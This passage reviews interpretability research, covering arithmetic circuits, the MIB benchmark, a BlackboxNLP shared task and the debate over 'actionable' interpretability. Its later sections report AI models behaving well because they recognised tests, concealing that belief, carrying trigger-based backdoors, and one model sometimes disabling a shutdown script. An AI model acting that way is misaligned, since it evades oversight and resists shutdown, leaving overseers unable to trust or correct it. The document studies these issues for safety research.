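Another limit is how these models split numbers into tokens. Column arithmetic requires separate digits, but Llama3-8B represents 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a token for each digit might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this. In models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether the circular structure emerged. When each number was a single token, several strategies were possible, and which one a model learned varied with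 the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

The models are also old by now, and four-token problems are easy compared with what current systems do. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that newer models still add using error-prone strategies rather than a reliable method, although larger models do better. This fits the heuristics account, but *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors in long calculations to attention that isn't precise enough to pick out the right token among many similar ones. A formula built on this idea matched the error rates in several tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm. Imprecise attention can hardly explain a mistake on "226 − 68 =", which has only two numbers to keep apart, so both explanations could be right for different problems.

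### A benchmark for interpretability methods

A faithfulness of 0.96 is hard to compare with results from other studies, because researchers define faithfulness differently and test it on different tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make results comparable by using common models, tasks and scores. Reusch is one of 23 authors, and the paper credits her with writing and editing. The tasks include simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right name. The models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B.

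One of the benchmark's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Here a circuit is a set of connections between components, and its faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and m is the gap in logits between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting problem. Connections outside the circuit carry values from the contrasting problem. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, and two scores combine the results:

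CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit that contains at most a fraction k of the model's connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is high when even small circuits do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model. A good CPR can come with a poor CMD. For example, a circuit that leaves out the parts of a model that make the right answer less likely can reach a faithfulness of 1.5. If that held at every size, CPR would be 1.5, which is excellent, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. CPR is therefore better for finding what helps a model do a task, and CMD for finding everything that affects its behaviour, including its mistakes.

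The table shows how the main methods rate a connection, with their CMD on the sentence-completion task (lower is better).

| Method | How it rates a connection | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | by chance | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Activation patching | by replacing its value and measuring the effect | 0.02 | 0.49 |
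| Attribution patching | by estimating that effect from gradients | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | by averaging the estimate over several steps between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mask optimisation | by learning which connections the model can do without | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average, and mask optimisation came close on CMD but needs too much memory for the larger models. Oddly, exact patching can do worse than an estimate of it, perhaps partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing, as Reusch and Belinkov found in their search model.

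In the other track, researchers look for a specific variable inside a model's vectors. In 17 + 25, for example, a model might represent the 1 that a person carries from the units to the tens. To test whether a particular part of the vectors holds this 1, the researchers replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

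Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on examples of the variable to find the directions that encode it, did best overall. That isn't surprising, because no other method learns its features from such examples. The more interesting result is that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons (here, the individual numbers in the vector), although both methods had the same help in selecting the relevant ones. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Llama-3.1, DAS scored 94, plain neurons 86 and sparse autoencoder features 80.

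For the carried 1, even DAS averaged only 54 in Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. This fits the finding that models don't do column arithmetic but doesn't prove it, since the models could represent the carry in a form these methods can't detect.

### The shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition. Reusch was on a team that entered the circuit track, and *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes its entry. The team kept the existing importance scores and improved how they were used to choose connections. It recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with a positive effect. Finally, it replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer linear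 programming, which looks for the best complete set of connections.

The chosen combinations beat the baseline in four of six test cases on CMD and in four of six on CPR, but the gains were small. The largest improvement in CPR was from 2.27 to 2.51, for Qwen-2.5 on sentence completion. The integer programming clearly raised the total importance of the selected connections, but faithfulness hardly changed. The team took this as a sign that the importance scores themselves are inaccurate, which no selection method can correct. The integer programming is also too slow for large models.

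The organisers, who included two members of the team, found no clear winner among the three teams in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The entry Reusch co-wrote was especially strong on CMD, while another entry, which averaged several scoring methods, did best on CPR.

Only one team entered the other track. It added non-linear steps to DAS, which raised the score for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70, but it made no progress on finding the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can construct a variable that the model doesn't have, a problem researchers already knew from probes.

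## The case for judging interpretability by its use

Researchers publish hundreds of interpretability papers a year, but few of the findings change how anyone builds, deploys or regulates a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field has enough methods and mainly lacks a standard for deciding when a finding is useful. Hadas Orgad of Harvard led the position paper, and Reusch is one of its twelve authors. It appeared at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference.

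They want "actionability" to become a core criterion for judging interpretability research. Work is actionable if its insights about a model guide actions that serve a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people wouldn't have made without the insight. A discovery that leads only to more interpretability papers therefore doesn't count, and neither does one that an engineer cites to support a change already planned. This condition is demanding because it's often hard to know what the engineer would have done otherwise.

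The paper describes degrees of actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions with code. Validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps.

A 2021 study by Mor Geva, another of the twelve authors, and her colleagues ranks low on both concreteness and validation. They found that MLPs work like a store of keys (the patterns that activate a neuron) and values (the vectors it adds), but they recommended no particular use. Model-editing methods, which build on that finding to change a fact in a model by altering a few of its weights, rank high on both because their developers specified the edits exactly and tested the results. Reusch and Belinkov's suggestions for more efficient generative retrieval are fairly concrete but not validated, while DOME, the editing method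 that applied their three-stage account, is both concrete and validated.

A reviewer who had judged the 2021 key-value study by its actionability would have rated it poorly, although useful methods later depended on it. Orgad and colleagues accept that such exploratory work is essential and don't ask every paper to have an immediate use.

### Why so few findings get used

Part of the problem is what the field rewards. A paper can get published for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on a common test, and these tests have become more realistic over time. Interpretability has no such agreed test. Orgad and colleagues point to an earlier analysis, which found that other researchers often cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas and rarely for a change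 to a model's training, architecture or evaluation.

The experiments are also often far from real use. Many examine how a small model chooses a single next token, whereas people use large models to write long answers. This criticism applies to Reusch's studies of four-token arithmetic problems and single-token document identifiers. Belinkov (2025), who heads her group, presented the arithmetic study as a scientific insight in his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, but said that interpretability had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models. It had not stopped language models from making mistakes such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years.

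Another weakness is that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. When the benchmark AxBench included ordinary methods, prompting and fine-tuning often steered a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its internal vectors. Orgad and colleagues also praise MIB, the benchmark Reusch co-wrote, for making comparisons possible. But MIB ranks interpretability methods against one another, which they elsewhere call "grading on a curve", so it can identify the method that finds the best circuit without testing whether anyone needs that circuit.

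Finally, most methods need specialist knowledge and direct access to a model's weights. Safety concerns are greatest for the most powerful models, whose developers usually keep the weights private. The developers' own researchers can study these models, but a university group like Reusch's mostly can't.

### How to test whether a finding is useful

The proposed tests depend on what people do with a finding. The table gives an example of each kind of use.

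| Use | Example | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a model's output | Removing harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data | Does the method beat prompting or fine-tuning? Does changing the identified part have the predicted effect? Does this work in other models, and does it leave other abilities intact? |
| Helping people use the output | Passing doubtful answers to a person | Do people do their task better? Do they understand the explanations? Do the explanations stay the same when the input hardly changes? |
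| Shaping future models and rules | Teaching chess grandmasters ideas found inside AlphaZero | For policy uses, can regulators and safety teams use the method, and does it make oversight cheaper? |

The robot example comes from a 2025 study that estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot's performance. The robot matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original data.

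The most important test is to compare interpretability with prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose a researcher uses sparse autoencoder features to make a model refuse more harmful requests. If a carefully worded prompt achieves the same result, a developer has little reason to learn the harder method, even if it describes the model accurately. Orgad and colleagues concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability does better. The comparison is most informative when both methods aim at the same result, and harder to apply when the purpose is to find out why a model did something, because a prompt may produce only a plausible story.

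The other tests of changes to a model are closer to what interpretability researchers already do. For example, the knockouts in the arithmetic study are good evidence that the neurons do what the researchers think, but not that anyone can use this knowledge to improve a model's arithmetic. A finding can therefore pass the test of faithfulness and still not be actionable.

Testing explanations usually requires experiments with people. Earlier research found that explanations don't reliably help users perform better, and an explanation can be correct without being understandable. A radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on a relevant symptom gains little from learning that two layers of a model interact.

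### The checklist applied to medical errors

The paper ends with a six-point checklist for researchers. A companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), explains the checklist in more detail and suggests starting from a problem, such as why a model invents answers to medical questions, instead of from a method, such as analysing attention patterns.

1. Define a goal. The researchers want to reduce the number of invented answers that a hospital's chatbot gives to patients.
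2. Identify the audience. The engineers who run the chatbot need to know when it is likely to fail. Doctors would need a different explanation, in medical terms.
3. Propose an action. Suppose the researchers find an internal signal that is weak when the model doesn't recognise the name of a drug. They propose that the chatbot pass a question to a nurse whenever the signal falls below a certain level.
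4. Validate it. They build this system and measure how many invented answers still reach patients.
5. Use realistic conditions. They test a large model on real patients' questions and examine its full answers, not only the next token.
6. Measure success by practical standards. They compare the signal with simply telling the model to admit when it is unsure, and with fine-tuning it to do so. They also check that the method works for other models and that it doesn't send the nurse hundreds of easy questions.

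The project could fail at the last step even if the signal is real. If the simple instruction catches just as many errors, the researchers have learned something about the model, but the hospital should use the instruction. Without this comparison, a paper could truthfully report that the signal reduced errors and still mislead readers about its value.

### Does alignment require interpretability?

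The paper's boldest claim is that alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimizes for. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone could credibly say that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions, or find every backdoor by testing its behaviour alone.

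The point about backdoors is the stronger of the two. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Testers can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so a model can pass every test and still have a backdoor. The question about deceptive capabilities is less helpful, because any model that can write a convincing villain has some ability to deceive. Safety depends on whether the model would use this ability against the people it works for.

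There is also evidence that behavioural tests can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well because it recognised them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% was clearly too low an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test, but the 8% isn't exact either, because altering a model's internals could also cause behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

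Newer methods can make such awareness easier to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal vectors in words, and a second to reconstruct the vectors from the descriptions. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the method than without it. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

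All this supports the claim that interpretability can uncover problems that behavioural tests miss, but not the stronger claim that it could fully establish a model's alignment. Someone who looks inside a model for a backdoor may not know what to look for either. In discussing regulation, Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models with public weights. Their reasoning also assumes that a model optimizes for something definite that researchers could in principle identify. If what it optimizes for varies with the situation, identifying it in one situation wouldn't establish how the model will behave in another.

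### The workshops

The position paper grew partly out of a workshop that Reusch co-organised at ICML in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. The workshop's call for papers (ICML, 2025) invited work on practical applications, comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and ways to measure real-world effects. It also invited papers that questioned whether actionability should be a goal.

According to the ICML programme, the invited talks covered different kinds of use. Been Kim opened the day with a talk on what people can learn from language models. Byron Wallace asked what, if anything, interpretability can do for healthcare, and Eric Wong spoke about explanations for experts. Sarah Schwettmann's talk, *AI Investigators for Understanding AI Systems* (2025), was about using AI to investigate AI systems. Jing Huang's contributed talk showed how a model's internal mechanisms can help predict whether it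 will answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. The position paper later used this work as an example of an actionable finding, because an operator could pass questions the model is likely to get wrong to another system.

Orgad and colleagues report that even at this workshop, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who explicitly called the work insufficiently actionable. The figure is hard to generalise. The share could be higher in the field as a whole, because people who submit to a workshop on actionability have presumably thought about uses more than most. But a single critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count, which could inflate the figure.

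In May 2026, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted a second edition of the workshop, scheduled for 9 October in San Francisco. On the page for COLM's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the organisers ask for work that goes "beyond theoretical analysis" and shows concrete improvements in alignment, robustness or real applications. All seven organisers, including Reusch, co-wrote the position paper, as did four of the 2025 speakers and panellists. The workshops and the paper therefore mostly represent one group's view, although that group has clearly found an audience. Wallace also taught a course on the subject in spring 2026, Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026).

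### Is safety the only use that matters?

Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, who described the Sonnet case, also want practical tests, but for the narrower purpose of making artificial general intelligence safe. They have given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now choose problems that could help with that goal. Since they can't study future models, they use a "proxy task", a problem in today's models that gives measurable feedback on the larger goal.

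Their experience with sparse autoencoders supports the case for such tests. The team spent much of 2024 on the method, mostly improving how well the features reconstructed a model's internal vectors, and later felt that they had learned little from this about whether the features were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, because it is very easy to fool oneself. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that applications can show whether a finding reflects the model or only the method of analysis.

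The DeepMind team is less attached to interpretability itself. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers first read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They stopped there, without analysing the model's internals. Nanda and colleagues say that their approach is no longer really mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. They don't call it applied interpretability either, which they take to mean solving a present-day problem for its own sake, such as monitoring current systems for misuse.

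Orgad and colleagues count both such present-day uses and improvements in performance. Some safety researchers object that better performance is a "dual use" problem, because the same insight can make models more capable and therefore more dangerous. The position paper replies that the field should serve human users, who need both safety and performance. This explains the preference for a broader goal, but it doesn't answer the objection. One of the paper's own success stories is Mamba, an alternative to the transformer whose design drew on an interpretability finding about how models use earlier text. If faster progress in AI is dangerous, such an advance has a downside that a measure of actionability will miss if it counts the advance only as a success.

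Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks and now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. The team also investigates why its models have misbehaved. This shift suggests that interpretability now has real users, but they are mostly safety teams with full access to their own companies' models. The shift is therefore weaker evidence for the wider range of uses that Orgad and colleagues have in mind.

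### The defence of curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered Nanda's post in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. The written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), describes how Galileo impressed the Venetian senators by showing them distant ships through his telescope, then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing practical to look for, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people a second example of intelligence that they can take apart, which could turn old philosophical questions, such as what it means to think, into scientific ones.

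A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and wasn't merely curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The example therefore supports research guided by important questions more than undirected research.

Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau as saying that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They reply that they don't disagree, since they want to track usefulness without demanding it of every paper. But Bau goes further than this summary. He says people should pursue these questions even if there is no practical reason to answer them, so he values understanding whether or not it becomes useful. He isn't against practical work, though. He ranks helping people understand and learn from AI as the most important of his lab's three aims, ahead of detecting deception and pure science.

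The main disagreement is about what happens when reviewers and funders adopt the new criterion. Curiosity-driven research loses nothing if they apply it only to work that promises a use. But if they treat it as a general mark of quality, as the phrase "core evaluation criterion" suggests, studies with no foreseeable use will be harder to publish. The effect on basic research depends largely on how much weight actionability gets against other merits, which the position paper doesn't specify.

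Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they think some of the field should pursue it. But they expect that too many researchers will choose it because it's enjoyable, and they suggest setting a time limit on exploration and then checking whether the results help with a real task. A commenter on their post replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

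The audience at the 2025 workshop seems to have been divided too. One attendee recalled that the panel was asked how interpretability could become more interesting to other fields. A panellist joked that there was no need to persuade anyone, and that people who didn't care about scientific understanding could add more GPUs. The audience applauded, but the panellists then all agreed that the matter was more complicated. The attendee thought that practical uses depend above all on experts from other fields. Wong's examples, in cosmology and gallbladder surgery, had come from working with astronomers and medical specialists.

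Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the ICML 2026 *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* around the continuing debate between pragmatic and more ambitious research. Another workshop, *Interpretability as a Science* (2026), is scheduled for 11 December at NeurIPS and will focus on rigorous foundations.

### Reusch's own position

Reusch has not published an individual position on AI risk or governance. She co-signed the position paper's claims about alignment and regulation, but the paper doesn't show how much weight she personally gives to each. Her co-author Fazl Barez has published his own research agenda. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) wants systems whose explanations let experts spot a model's errors and let automated tools fix them.

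Reusch is more modest when speaking for herself. In her slides, she aims for a search model whose collection is easy to change. This aim is actionable in the paper's sense, but it concerns maintaining a search engine, not the dangers of advanced AI.
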